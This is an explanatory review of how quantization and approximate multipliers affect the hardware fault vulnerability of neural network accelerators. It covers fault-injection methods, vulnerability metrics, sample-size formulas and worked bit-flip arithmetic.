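# Fault vulnerability of approximated and quantized neural networks

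## How a quantized network runs on a chip, and where faults strike

The fault vulnerability of a neural network is the accuracy it loses when the hardware running it malfunctions. Quantization and approximate multipliers, two common ways of saving energy, both affect it. With quantization, a chip stores and computes the network's values as small integers, usually 8 bits long, instead of floating-point numbers (the usual computer format for fractions). Approximate multipliers are circuits that engineers have simplified to save area and power, and they return slightly wrong products for some inputs. Researchers mostly measure how these methods affect fault vulnerability through fault injection, in which they deliberately alter bits in a simulated or real chip and record how the network's output changes.

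Faults in these networks matter in practice wherever the networks run on little power and errors are dangerous, as in cars and spacecraft. Taheri (2025), in *Methods for Reliability Assessment and Enhancement of Deep Neural Networks Hardware Accelerators*, notes that the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, at its strictest level, allows a hardware component fewer than 10 failures per billion hours.

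### A layer as multiplications and additions

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons that all perform the same small calculation. Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, give it as a weighted sum:

y = Φ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ + b)

The w's are the weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The x's are the activations, which come from the previous layer (or, in the first layer, from the image's pixels) and so differ from one image to the next. The bias b is a constant, also set during training. Φ is the activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Faults in weights and activations differ mainly in how long they last. A corrupted weight in memory affects every image until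 the chip reloads it, while a corrupted activation affects only the current image.

Nearly all the work therefore consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a weight for every input. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the image and reuses it at each position. LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits that is common in fault studies, needs about 400,000 multiplications, and the slightly larger ResNet-8 needs 40 million, according to Ahmadilivani, Barbareschi and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation and Fault Resiliency of DNN Accelerators*. Larger image networks need tens of billions. Accelerators, the chips that specialise in this work, therefore contain many multipliers. Armeniakos and colleagues count about 64,000 multiply-and-add units in Google's Tensor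 Processing Unit (TPU). On such a chip, a small saving in the multiplier design is repeated thousands of times.

### Eight-bit integers

Networks usually train in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. To run them on integer hardware, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, tied each real number r to an integer q through the relation r = S(q − Z), a scheme that Google adopted in its TensorFlow Lite software. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, spell out the conversion from a real number x to an integer. For 8 bits it is

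q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 255)

The scale s is the size of one integer step, measured in the original units. The zero point z is the integer that represents exactly zero. Rounding picks the nearest step. An unsigned 8-bit integer can only hold values from 0 to 255, so clamping changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. The integer q represents the real value s(q − z).

Suppose a layer's values run from −1.0 to 4.1. A scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 50 cover that range exactly. The value 1.234 divided by 0.02 is 61.7, which rounds to 62. Adding 50 gives 112, which the chip stores as the bits 01110000. Converting back gives 0.02 × (112 − 50) = 1.24, an error of 0.006. The rounding error is never more than half a step, here 0.01. Clamping can cause a much larger error. A value of 5.0 would require the integer 300, so the chip stores 255, which represents 4.1. A larger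 scale would cover 5.0 but would make rounding coarser for every other value.

Many chips use simpler variants. Symmetric quantization fixes the zero point at 0 and often uses signed integers from −128 to 127. This suits weights, which tend to be spread evenly around zero. Some designs also restrict the scale to a power of two, so they can rescale a number just by shifting its bits. Nagel and colleagues estimate that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for weights and activations by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

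The largest product of two positive signed 8-bit numbers is 127 × 127 = 16,129, and the sum of three such products overflows a signed 16-bit register. Chips therefore add the products in a wider accumulator, typically 32 bits, and store the bias at the same width. When the sum is complete, the hardware rescales it, rounds it and clamps it to 8 bits for the next layer. Rescaling discards the lowest bits of the sum and clamping caps very large values, so an error in the accumulator may shrink or vanish before the next layer reads the result, as Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*.

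### One processing element at work

A systolic array is a grid of processing elements, each of which multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum and hands data to its neighbours at every tick of the clock. Pappalardo, Piri and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient hardware for Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, built one in the output-stationary layout, in which weights flow down the grid, activations flow across it from left to right, and each sum stays where it is. In one clock cycle a processing element does the following:

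1. It multiplies the weight arriving from above by the activation arriving from the left.
2. It adds the product to the sum in its accumulator.
3. It passes the weight to the element below.
4. It passes the activation to the element on its right.

If an element receives the weights 3, −2 and 5 over three cycles, along with the activations 10, 4 and 7, its accumulator goes from 0 to 30, then to 22, then to 57. The element below receives the same weights one cycle later and pairs them with different activations. Each column applies one set of weights, and each row handles one set of activations, such as a patch of the image. Each row and column starts one cycle after the previous one so that each weight meets the right activation. Convolutions run on the same grid once software has rearranged the image patches into the rows of a matrix. If a layer is bigger than the array, the chip splits the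 layer into tiles and sends them through the same elements in turn.

In the weight-stationary layout, which Google's TPU and the array of Jonckers and colleagues use, each element holds one weight while activations flow across and partial sums flow down. The layout determines how far an error travels. *SAFFIRA* (Pappalardo, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025), a fault simulator for systolic arrays, models a corrupted value as moving one element per clock cycle in the direction that kind of value normally flows. In a 28 × 28 output-stationary array, a weight corrupted as it enters the top row spoils one product in each of the 28 elements in its column, while a weight corrupted in the bottom row spoils only one product.

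### Where faults come from

*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective servers by researchers at Stanford and Google, divides hardware faults into transient and permanent ones. Transient faults occur when a particle, such as a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, frees electric charge in the silicon. Enough charge in the wrong spot flips a stored or computed bit. The strike doesn't damage the circuit, so the next value to pass through is correct.

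Permanent faults can come from manufacturing defects, design mistakes or ageing. Defects affect some chips, while a design mistake affects nearly every chip built from that design. Ageing raises the voltage at which transistors switch, which according to Taheri leads first to timing errors and then to lasting faults. Low supply voltage causes more intermittent faults. Manufacturers leave a safety margin in voltage and speed, and designers who lower the voltage to save energy use up that margin. Transistors vary slightly from manufacturing, so some produce wrong outputs before others do, and they may do so only at certain temperatures or under certain loads.

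Defects are more common than the industry intends. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips per million are defective despite passing factory tests, and that about 1,000 per million corrupt results without warning. Among machine-learning accelerators already known to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 45 days. That is far above the rate of errors from radiation, but it applies only to defective chips.

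Experiments replace this variety with two simple models. A single bit flip, which inverts one bit once, represents a transient fault. The wrong value lasts for one clock cycle in logic, but in memory it stays until something overwrites it. A stuck-at fault represents a permanent fault and holds a wire or bit at 0 or 1 in every operation. It causes an error only when the correct value is the opposite one, as *FLARE* (2026) notes for weight registers.

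Both models simplify how real hardware fails. A stuck input bit on a simple multiplier gives the same wrong product every time, but Vavelidou and colleagues found defective processors that produced different results for the same instruction and inputs, depending on what else the chip had been doing. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a very large gate-level simulation of a graphics processor in which single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns that reached the output. The simple models are still useful for comparing two designs under identical conditions, but less so for predicting how often a particular chip will fail in service.

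### Five places a fault can hit

In an output-stationary array with 8-bit weights and activations, the main fault locations differ in bit width and in how much of the calculation depends on them.

| Location | Typical width | What one flipped bit corrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | 8 bits | Every product that uses the weight, for every image, until the chip reloads it |
| Stored activation | 8 bits | Every product that uses the activation, for one image |
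| Multiplier input | 8 bits | One product, or several if the element passes the wrong value on |
| Multiplier output | 16 bits | One product, and so one sum |
| Accumulator | 32 bits | One sum, possibly by a very large amount |

Which of these a study includes depends partly on what it assumes about protection. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (Vinck, Jonckers et al., 2026), which covers designs for spacecraft, leaves out the main memories on the grounds that error-correcting codes protect them with little overhead, while protecting the processing elements takes a lot of area and power. It flips bits in the inputs, weights, biases, accumulators and outputs of a processing element. Software tools often skip the hardware and flip one bit directly in a layer's weights or results. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola et al., 2026) argues that this misses how errors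 spread, since one flip in a hardware register can produce several wrong outputs. Its simulator also reaches the control bits that indicate when an element's data are valid, which have no counterpart among the weights and activations.

Jonckers and colleagues found that in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, up to about 25% of the flips in the 32-bit accumulators changed the predicted class, while flips in the array's 8-bit registers had very little effect. They explain that a 32-bit register can hold a far larger error, and that an accumulator keeps its contents for many cycles, so there is more time for a flip to corrupt a value that matters. The highest rate also varied between networks, falling to about 2.5% for LeNet on the same digits and rising to 30% for LeNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the rise to the photograph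 network's lower accuracy (70.8% against 98.6%), which leaves thinner margins between classes. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the accuracy, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Averages over all fault locations are much lower. Vinck and colleagues injected 102,600 faults into each version of two larger networks, and fewer than 0.3% turned a correct classification into a wrong one. A study's choice of location can therefore greatly change its headline figure. A fault's location also limits what an approximate multiplier could do, because the multiplier cannot absorb an error that arises later, in the accumulator.

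### Why approximation might help or hurt

Approximate computing saves energy, time or chip area by accepting small errors in calculations whose results need not be exact. Quantization is one form of it, and replacing exact multipliers with simplified ones is another.

One would expect a design that already makes errors to tolerate fewer additional ones. In *Approximate Fault-Tolerant Neural Network Systems*, Traiola, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024) argue that approximation removes redundancy, in the form of spare precision and circuitry, that fault tolerance normally relies on. *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators* also suggests that even the small accuracy changes from approximate multipliers may make a network more sensitive to permanent faults.

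Yet Pappalardo and colleagues found a large effect in the opposite direction. They ran LeNet-5 on their 28 × 28 array and flipped single bits in the weights entering the processing elements. With exact 16-bit arithmetic, 23.24% of the faults were critical, meaning that they changed the predicted class or cut its confidence by more than 5%. Exact 8-bit arithmetic reduced the share to 12.34%, and 8-bit arithmetic with one particular approximate multiplier reduced it to 2.83%, while lowering fault-free accuracy by less than one percentage point. The multiplier accounts for a factor of a little over four in the eightfold reduction they report, and the shorter integers account for the rest. Of the four other approximate multipliers they tried, one made almost no difference and three produced more critical faults than exact 8-bit arithmetic.

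## How fault vulnerability is defined and measured

### A fault injection campaign, step by step

A fault injection campaign compares runs of a network with and without faults. Taheri, Riazati and colleagues (2023), in *DeepAxe*, describe a tool for choosing which layers of a network to approximate, and its campaigns follow a typical pattern:

1. Run the network without faults over the whole test set and record its accuracy. Engineers call this the golden run.
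2. Pick a fault at random, in this case one bit of one neuron's output in one layer.
3. Flip the bit, run the whole test set again and record the accuracy.
4. Undo the flip, pick another fault and repeat until the sample is large enough.
5. Average the accuracies of the faulty runs.

Simulating a fault at the hardware level also requires choosing when it occurs. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) identifies a transient fault by the storage cell it hits and the clock cycle when it hits.

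Step 3 applies the same flip to every image, although a real particle strike on an activation would affect only one. The result is therefore the average damage over all the images the strike might have hit. Tonetto and colleagues instead inject 500 separate faults per layer for each image, nearly 42 million in all. For permanent faults, step 3 is realistic because a defect affects every image.

### Fault vulnerability and total loss

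Fault vulnerability is a difference between two accuracies of the same network:

fault vulnerability = fault-free accuracy − average accuracy under faults

For an approximated network, the starting point is therefore the approximated network's own fault-free accuracy. Taheri and colleagues use this definition, and they treat fault resiliency as its opposite. The accuracy that the network lost when approximate multipliers replaced the exact ones is the approximation loss, which fault vulnerability leaves out. Adding the two gives the total loss against the exact, fault-free network:

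total loss = approximation loss + fault vulnerability

The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking. Suppose an engineer tests an exact design and an approximate one with the same five faults (the numbers are invented):

| | Exact design | Approximate design |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-free accuracy | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| Accuracy under each fault | 98.0, 97.9, 98.0, 60.1, 96.0% | 91.0, 90.8, 91.0, 72.2, 90.0% |
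| Average accuracy under faults | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| Fault vulnerability | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Total loss against the exact, fault-free design | 8.0 points | 11.0 points |

The approximate design is half as vulnerable to faults as the exact design, but the exact design is three points more accurate under faults. Total loss also favors the exact design because both designs are compared with the same reference. Fault vulnerability isolates the effect of faults, so researchers need it to learn whether approximate multipliers absorb errors. Someone choosing a chip would care more about the accuracies themselves, and mostly about fault-free accuracy, since faults are rare. The approximate design is seven points less accurate even when no faults occur.

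The fourth of the five faults also causes nearly all the damage in both designs. An average would not show this, and a sample that missed that fault would make both designs look almost immune.

### Masked, tolerable and critical faults

Accuracy counts right and wrong answers, so errors can cancel out: a fault that turns a wrong answer into a right one raises the score. Other measures classify each fault by comparing the network's output with the golden run, whatever the correct answer was. Pappalardo and colleagues, whose network outputs a probability for each of ten digits, use these categories:

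- A masked fault leaves all ten probabilities exactly as they were.
- A tolerable fault changes the probabilities but not the predicted digit, and the top probability stays above 0.95 times its fault-free value.
- A critical fault changes the predicted digit, or pushes the top probability below 0.95 times its fault-free value.

If the golden run gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.90, the threshold is 0.855. A fault that lowers the probability to 0.88 is tolerable, but one that lowers it to 0.80 is critical, even though the network still predicts 7.

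A large fall in the share of masked faults need not bring an equally large rise in the share of critical ones. With exact 8-bit multipliers, 64.65% of the faults that Pappalardo and colleagues injected were masked and 12.34% were critical. One of their approximate multipliers cut the masked share to 26.96% but raised the critical share only to 17.34%, because most of the faults that it no longer masked became tolerable. Another lowered fault-free accuracy to 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. With that multiplier, 68.76% of the faults were critical, yet the network's fault vulnerability could not exceed 9.8 percentage points because it had no more accuracy to lose.

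Many studies instead report rates of silent data corruption (SDC), in which the system finishes its task and delivers an altered result without any warning. Traiola and colleagues distinguish it from a crash, in which the system stops, and a hang, in which it never finishes. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, adapted the idea to classifiers, which produce a ranked list of classes instead of a single correct output:

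- SDC-1 is the share of faults that change the top-ranked class.
- SDC-5 is the share that put in first place a class from outside the golden run's top five.
- SDC-10% is the share that change the top class's confidence score by more than 10% of its fault-free value, in either direction.

They define SDC-20% in the same way. The drop from 0.90 to 0.80 in the example above counts towards SDC-10% but not SDC-1. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 also counts towards SDC-10%, but Pappalardo and colleagues would call it tolerable.

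The gap between these rates depends on the number of classes. Li and colleagues found little difference in networks with 1,000 classes, where a corrupted answer usually falls outside the original top five and has a very different score. With ten classes, the corrupted answer often comes from the original top five, so SDC-5 was much lower than SDC-1. Studies also use different denominators. Li and colleagues count only faults that reach a program-visible value, whereas Tonetto and colleagues divide by all injected faults, which gives lower percentages for the same behaviour.

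By definition, SDC-5 cannot exceed SDC-1, and SDC-20% cannot exceed SDC-10%. Some published tables contradict this. For example, Taheri reports an SDC-1 of 3.18% and an SDC-5 of 28.04% for a 16-bit LeNet-5, and an SDC-10% of 46.5% and an SDC-20% of 84.5% for VGG-16, a larger image network. These figures must use other definitions or contain mistakes, so they are not comparable with those from other studies.

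Taheri also proposes a measure called faulty distance. It multiplies the difference between the two predicted class numbers by one minus the cosine similarity of the two output vectors (a score of how closely they point the same way). But class numbers are arbitrary labels. Mistaking a 3 for an 8 is no worse than mistaking it for a 4, yet it counts five times as much if the vectors are equally dissimilar. Positive and negative distances also cancel in an average. For a 16-bit LeNet-5 with permanent faults, the average was −0.04, close to the ideal of zero, although 77.84% of the results were misclassifications.

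### How many faults to inject

Testing every possible fault is rarely feasible. Tyagi and colleagues count about 3.5 billion fault sites in MobileNet, a compact image classifier, and at one second per site a full test would take 111 years. Campaigns therefore use random samples, and many take the sample size from a formula that Leveugle and colleagues published in 2009:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

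Here N is the number of possible faults and n is the number to inject. The margin of error is e, and p is the expected share of faults that have the effect being measured, such as changing the predicted class. The value t comes from the normal distribution and sets the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

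When N is very large, the formula approaches n = t²p(1 − p) / e². A 1% margin of error then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 faults at 95% confidence and 16,641 at 99% confidence. These numbers are nearly the same for a network with a billion possible faults as for one with a trillion.

A smaller fault space requires fewer injections. Pappalardo and colleagues count two possible faults for each bit of the weight input (forcing it to 0 or to 1). With 8-bit weights and the 784 elements of their array, that gives 2 × 8 × 784 = 12,544 faults. For a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence, the formula gives a sample of 7,153, or 57% of the faults. They report injecting 19%, the share the formula would give for a fault space nearly six times as large, so their count may leave something out, such as which layer the network is computing when the fault occurs.

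Solving the large-N formula for the margin gives e = t√(p(1 − p) / n). With 600 faults at 95% confidence, the worst-case margin is 1.96 × 0.5 / √600 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 16 times as many faults. Smaller samples are common because campaigns are slow. Taheri and colleagues chose 600 to 1,000 faults per network after checking that the average accuracy stayed within 0.1% of that of a full-sized sample.

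That check matters because the formula is for a proportion, the share of faults that have a given yes-or-no outcome. Average accuracy usually varies less from fault to fault than a yes-or-no outcome, so the 4-point margin may be wider than necessary. The danger is that a small sample may miss or over-represent rare faults that do great damage, like the fourth one in the invented example.

Comparing two designs widens the margin of error. If each has an independent sample of 600 faults, the worst-case margin on the difference between their proportions is about 5.7 percentage points. Injecting the same faults into both designs reduces this margin, because much of the sampling error then affects both equally.

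Even a 1-point margin of error is too wide to be informative for rare outcomes. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the 2017 work, lists results for six 8-bit image classifiers in which 0.15% to 0.8% of faults changed the output. If the true rate is 0.3%, a campaign of 9,604 faults will measure it to within about 0.11 points, still more than a third of the rate itself. A campaign of 600 faults would on average find fewer than two faults that change the output.

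### Damage per fault and damage per hour

All the measures so far assume that a fault has happened. How often a chip fails in service also depends on how often faults happen, and so on how much circuitry is exposed to them. Li and colleagues (2017) combine the two by calculating a failure rate for each component and adding the rates up:

failures per billion hours = Σ (raw fault rate per megabit × megabits in the component × SDC probability)

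For chips with 16-nanometre transistors, they estimate a raw rate of 20.49 bit flips per megabit per billion hours. They apply this rate to an enlarged version of Eyeriss, a research accelerator, whose main buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or about 6.1 megabits. The buffer would suffer around 125 flips per billion hours. If 1% of those flips changed the predicted class, the buffer would cause about 1.3 failures per billion hours. If 8% did, the buffer alone would reach the limit of 10 that the strictest level of the road-vehicle standard sets for the whole chip.

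A design can therefore improve on one measure and not on the other. For ConvNet, a small network that classifies colour photographs into ten classes, Li and colleagues calculated 1.73 failures per billion hours from faults in the arithmetic units with a 32-bit fixed-point format and 0.84 with a 16-bit one. Halving the number of exposed bits would account for almost all of that improvement, even if each fault were as likely to cause a failure as before. Similarly, cutting stored weights from 32 bits to 8 leaves a quarter as many bits for particles to hit. Even if each hit became twice as likely to cause a failure, the memory would cause only half as many failures per hour.

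Approximate multipliers reduce exposure much less. The smallest of the three that Taheri and colleagues tested occupies 635.0 square micrometres, 13% less than the exact circuit's 729.8. If faults strike in proportion to area, 13% fewer will hit it. But the registers and accumulators around it stay the same size, and Li and colleagues exclude pure logic circuits from their calculation because particles upset them far less often than they upset storage cells. For transient faults, any large benefit from an approximate multiplier would therefore have to come from less damage per fault.

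Damage per fault can still be a fair guide to the failure rate. Tyagi and colleagues compared the two for ten networks, counting a fault as a failure when it reduced accuracy by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 20%, accuracy under faults correlated at −0.90 with the failure rate, so networks that kept more accuracy failed less often. With a threshold of 40%, the correlation weakened to −0.53, so an average over all faults is a weaker guide to how often the worst ones occur.

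### Simulation, emulation and beam tests

Researchers can inject faults into a program, a model of the chip or the chip itself. The more realistic methods generally take more time or money.

| Method | Where the faults go | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only simulation | Weights and activations in a program such as PyTorch | Lowest | Ignores how the chip stores and reuses values |
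| Array simulation, as in *SAFFIRA* | Values moving through a software model of the systolic array | Low | Leaves out control signals |
| Register-transfer simulation | Any register in the chip's design, in any clock cycle | Very high for a whole chip | Too slow for large campaigns |
| Hardware emulation | A working programmable chip, graphics processor or other processor | Requires a working implementation of the network on the hardware | Reaches only the bits that the tools can access |
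| Beam test | A physical chip in a beam of particles | Requires a finished chip and time at a radiation facility | Nobody can choose which bit a particle hits |

Traiola and colleagues describe neutron beams as the most realistic method. A beam strikes every part of the chip, including control circuits that a simulator might omit, and the test records crashes as well as wrong answers. But beam tests are a poor way to find out why a particular multiplier hides faults, because the experimenter sees the wrong output without knowing which bit flipped. They also need a physical chip for every design, which is a serious obstacle when comparing dozens of multipliers that exist only as circuit descriptions. Emulation on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, avoids manufacturing each design, but the FPGA's circuits differ physically from those of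 the final chip.

Register-transfer simulation works from the chip's design files and calculates the value in every register after each clock cycle. Tyagi and colleagues report that it is four to five orders of magnitude slower than running the network in ordinary software. To check their method, they simulated every possible fault in one small convolutional layer, which took 2.6 billion simulations and 216,000 processor hours.

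*SAFFIRA*, the array simulator from the previous section, is a compromise that, according to Taheri, represents the array with equations instead of simulating its circuits. The main equation is the multiply-and-add step of a processing element, and a fixed rule assigns each step to one element and one clock cycle. To inject a fault, the tool changes a value at a chosen step, and the equations propagate the error. The tool uses the equations only for the layer under test, and PyTorch computes the rest of the network at full speed. Taheri measured 16.3 simulations per second, compared with 5.8 for an earlier tool that combined software and hardware models and 0.007 for register-transfer simulation.

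Tonetto and colleagues point out that such equations omit the array's control signals and wiring. In the array they studied, each element has a "valid" bit, and a fault that clears it makes the element skip one multiplication. A second control bit makes the element take the sum from the element above. If a fault sets that bit during a calculation, the wrong sum replaces the right one. The bit also travels downwards, so the same happens in every element below.

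Their own tool reaches these bits with little added run time because it simulates only the array at register-transfer level, and only for the one tile of one layer that contains the fault. Campaigns took 9.91 hours on average, against 9.55 hours for software-only injection. Simulating the complete chip would be impractical. The first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, took an hour and 16 minutes on the full chip model and under six seconds on the array alone.

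Tonetto and colleagues then used both methods on the same ten 8-bit networks. Software-only injection changed the predicted class in 2.98% of cases on average, and injection into the array's registers did so in 0.55%. They estimate that software-only injection overstates vulnerability by a factor of 5.3. Many register faults never reach the layer's output. For example, a corrupted weight has no effect when it is multiplied by an activation of zero.

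Software-only injection overstated vulnerability by less than 2 times for GoogLeNet but by almost 11 times for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer. Because the overstatement varied, it distorted comparisons between networks and even reversed some rankings. For example, software-only injection put DeiT-T at 9.95% and MobileNetV2 at 2.67%, while the register-level figures were 0.91% and 1.00%.

Tyagi and colleagues found the opposite error. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, software-only injection predicted an average accuracy loss of 0.7 points, while their hardware-based estimate was 11.4 points. Most of the gap came from faults in the global control registers, which sequence data and generate addresses, and which software-only injection cannot reach. These registers make up 11.3% of the storage cells in NVDLA, the Nvidia accelerator design they used. A fault there usually crashes the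 accelerator, and they count a crash as zero accuracy. In their simulations of four networks, between 4.8% and 7.1% of transient faults caused a crash.

The two results are compatible. Tonetto and colleagues inject faults only into the array, which doesn't contain the global control registers. When Tyagi and colleagues exclude those registers, their hardware-based estimate also shows slightly less damage than software-only injection. They explain that flipping a weight in software corrupts every output that depends on it, while a register on the chip may hold that weight for only a few multiplications. Software-only injection thus overestimates the damage from faults in the data and misses faults in the global control logic.

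Leaving out control faults can also overstate the benefit of an approximate multiplier, which changes what happens to corrupted data but doesn't help when the accelerator crashes. Suppose a multiplier cuts failures from data faults to a quarter, roughly the effect that Pappalardo and colleagues measured for flips in the weight inputs. If control faults had caused half of all failures, the total would fall only to 62.5% of its former level, an improvement of 1.6 times instead of four.

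## What a flipped bit does to an 8-bit number

An 8-bit integer is a sum of powers of two, so the size of the error from a single bit flip depends only on which bit flips. Bit numbers run from 0 on the right to 7 on the left. Flipping bit k from 0 to 1 adds 2ᵏ steps, and flipping it from 1 to 0 subtracts 2ᵏ steps.

The layer in the earlier example, with a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 50, stored the value 1.24 as the integer 112, or 01110000. Eight different flips can hit that number:

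| Flipped bit | Change in steps | New integer | Real value it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +128 | 240 | 3.80 |
| 6 | −64 | 48 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −32 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −16 | 96 | 0.92 |
| 3 | +8 | 120 | 1.40 |
| 2 | +4 | 116 | 1.32 |
| 1 | +2 | 114 | 1.28 |
| 0 | +1 | 113 | 1.26 |

Any flip produces one of the 256 integers the format can hold, so the real value stays between −1.0 and 4.1. The worst flip changes that value by 2.56, about half the layer's range.

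Signed integers follow the same rule. In two's complement, the usual signed format, the top bit counts as −128 instead of +128. Flipping it turns 5 into −123 or −3 into 125. Most weights are close to zero, so this flip typically turns a small weight into one of the largest in magnitude in the layer.

The effect of a 128-step change depends on the step size. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* that errors from bit flips grow in proportion to the range of values the integers represent. Suppose nearly all the weights in a layer lie between −0.1 and 0.1, but one outlier is 1.0. Symmetric quantization must cover the outlier, so each step is 1/127, or about 0.008. A flipped sign bit then moves any weight in the layer by about 1.0, ten times the size of the largest ordinary weight. Without the outlier, the same flip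 would move it by about 0.1.

### The exponent in floating-point numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form an integer e, and 23 fraction bits m. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, give its value as

value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × 1.m

In 0.5, the sign and fraction bits are all zero and e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, which changes the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a zero in the top exponent bit, and nearly all trained weights are in this range, so flipping that bit almost always makes the weight enormous.

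Flipping many other floating-point bits has little effect. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, took 16 models and flipped the same bit in every number of the part under test. Flipping any one of the lowest 15 fraction bits of a 32-bit number, nearly half its bits, worsened results by less than 1%. Damage rose through the higher fraction bits, and flips in the exponent made the models collapse.

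Shorter floating-point formats have the same weakness. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flipped bits in 16-bit numbers while the small language model Phi answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 62.79% when the top exponent bit flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% for the other positions. The language models in the study recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the exponent as in float32.

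Breier and colleagues compared the formats on a physical memory chip. They loaded it with up to 4 megabytes of a network's weights, fired one electromagnetic pulse at it, and ran the network with the corrupted weights. The pulse changed between 6% and 7.5% of the bits on average, whatever the format. In one block of 32-bit floating-point weights, values that had ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 now ranged over about ±3.4 × 10³⁸, and every 32-bit floating-point model became roughly as accurate as guessing. The 8-bit version of VGG-11, an image classifier, kept 68.1% accuracy, almost exactly its normal level, when the pulse hit its middle layers. Its accuracy fell to 0.15% when the pulse hit the first layers, so limiting the size of each error doesn't protect a network from many errors in a sensitive place.

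However, the experiment probably makes the integer models look more robust than they are. The pulse overwrote many bytes with all ones or nearly all ones. In a floating-point exponent, that pattern produces a huge number or an invalid one. Breier and colleagues write that in an integer it gives the largest value the format allows, but in the two's-complement format they describe, eight ones represent −1, which is only one step from zero. Uniformly random bit flips at the same rate would probably have harmed the integer models more.

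### The average damage of a random flip

If a random flip is equally likely to hit any bit of a b-bit integer, its average size is the sum of all the bit values divided by the number of bits. The values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ᵇ⁻¹ add up to 2ᵇ − 1, which gives

average change = (2ᵇ − 1) / b steps

For 8 bits this is 255 / 8, or about 32 steps. Dividing by the 2ᵇ values that each format can hold lets us compare formats that cover the same real range. The result is close to 1/b. It is about 6% of the range at 16 bits, 12% at 8 bits and 23% at 4 bits, so a single flip moves a 4-bit number nearly four times as far as a 16-bit one.

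A 4-bit number also has only a quarter as many bits to hit. Suppose that each bit has a 0.1% chance of flipping and that a network has a million weights:

| Bits per weight | Average change per flip | Share of the range | Expected flips | Total change, in full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,096 steps | 6.2% | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 31.9 steps | 12.5% | 8,000 | 996 |
| 4 | 3.75 steps | 23.4% | 4,000 | 938 |

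By this arithmetic, the two effects nearly cancel when the flip rate per bit is fixed, but the shorter format would appear more vulnerable if an experiment injected the same number of flips into each version of a network. Stutz and colleagues fix the rate per bit because they model memory running at such a low voltage that any cell may fail.

This simple model covers only the numbers, not the structure of the network. It treats a weight in the first layer as equally important to one in the last, and it leaves out ReLU, clamping and the zero activations that cancel the effect of a wrong weight. It also assumes that the integers cover the same range at every bit width, although a designer may choose a narrower range for 4-bit weights to keep the steps small.

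Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, ran small classifiers of satellite images on a microcontroller and flipped random weight bits one after another until a prediction changed. Contrary to what one would expect from the arithmetic, low-order bits accounted for most of the silent mispredictions. Flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights rarely caused a silent misprediction and tended to crash the program instead, which is also a failure. Multiplying by a wrong weight would not normally crash a program, and the paper gives no mechanism, so the pattern may be peculiar to that software.

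### A theoretical ranking of number formats

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated the expected squared error that bit flips cause in a neuron's weighted sum. They rank four ways of storing weights, from most to least resilient:

1. **Binary.** Each weight is −1 or +1 and takes up one bit, so a flip always changes it by 2.
2. **Integer.** A flip changes the weight by at most half the range.
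3. **Affine-quantized.** The weights are integers with a shared scale and zero point, as in the 8-bit scheme described earlier.
4. **Floating point.** A flip in the exponent can multiply the weight by an astronomical factor.

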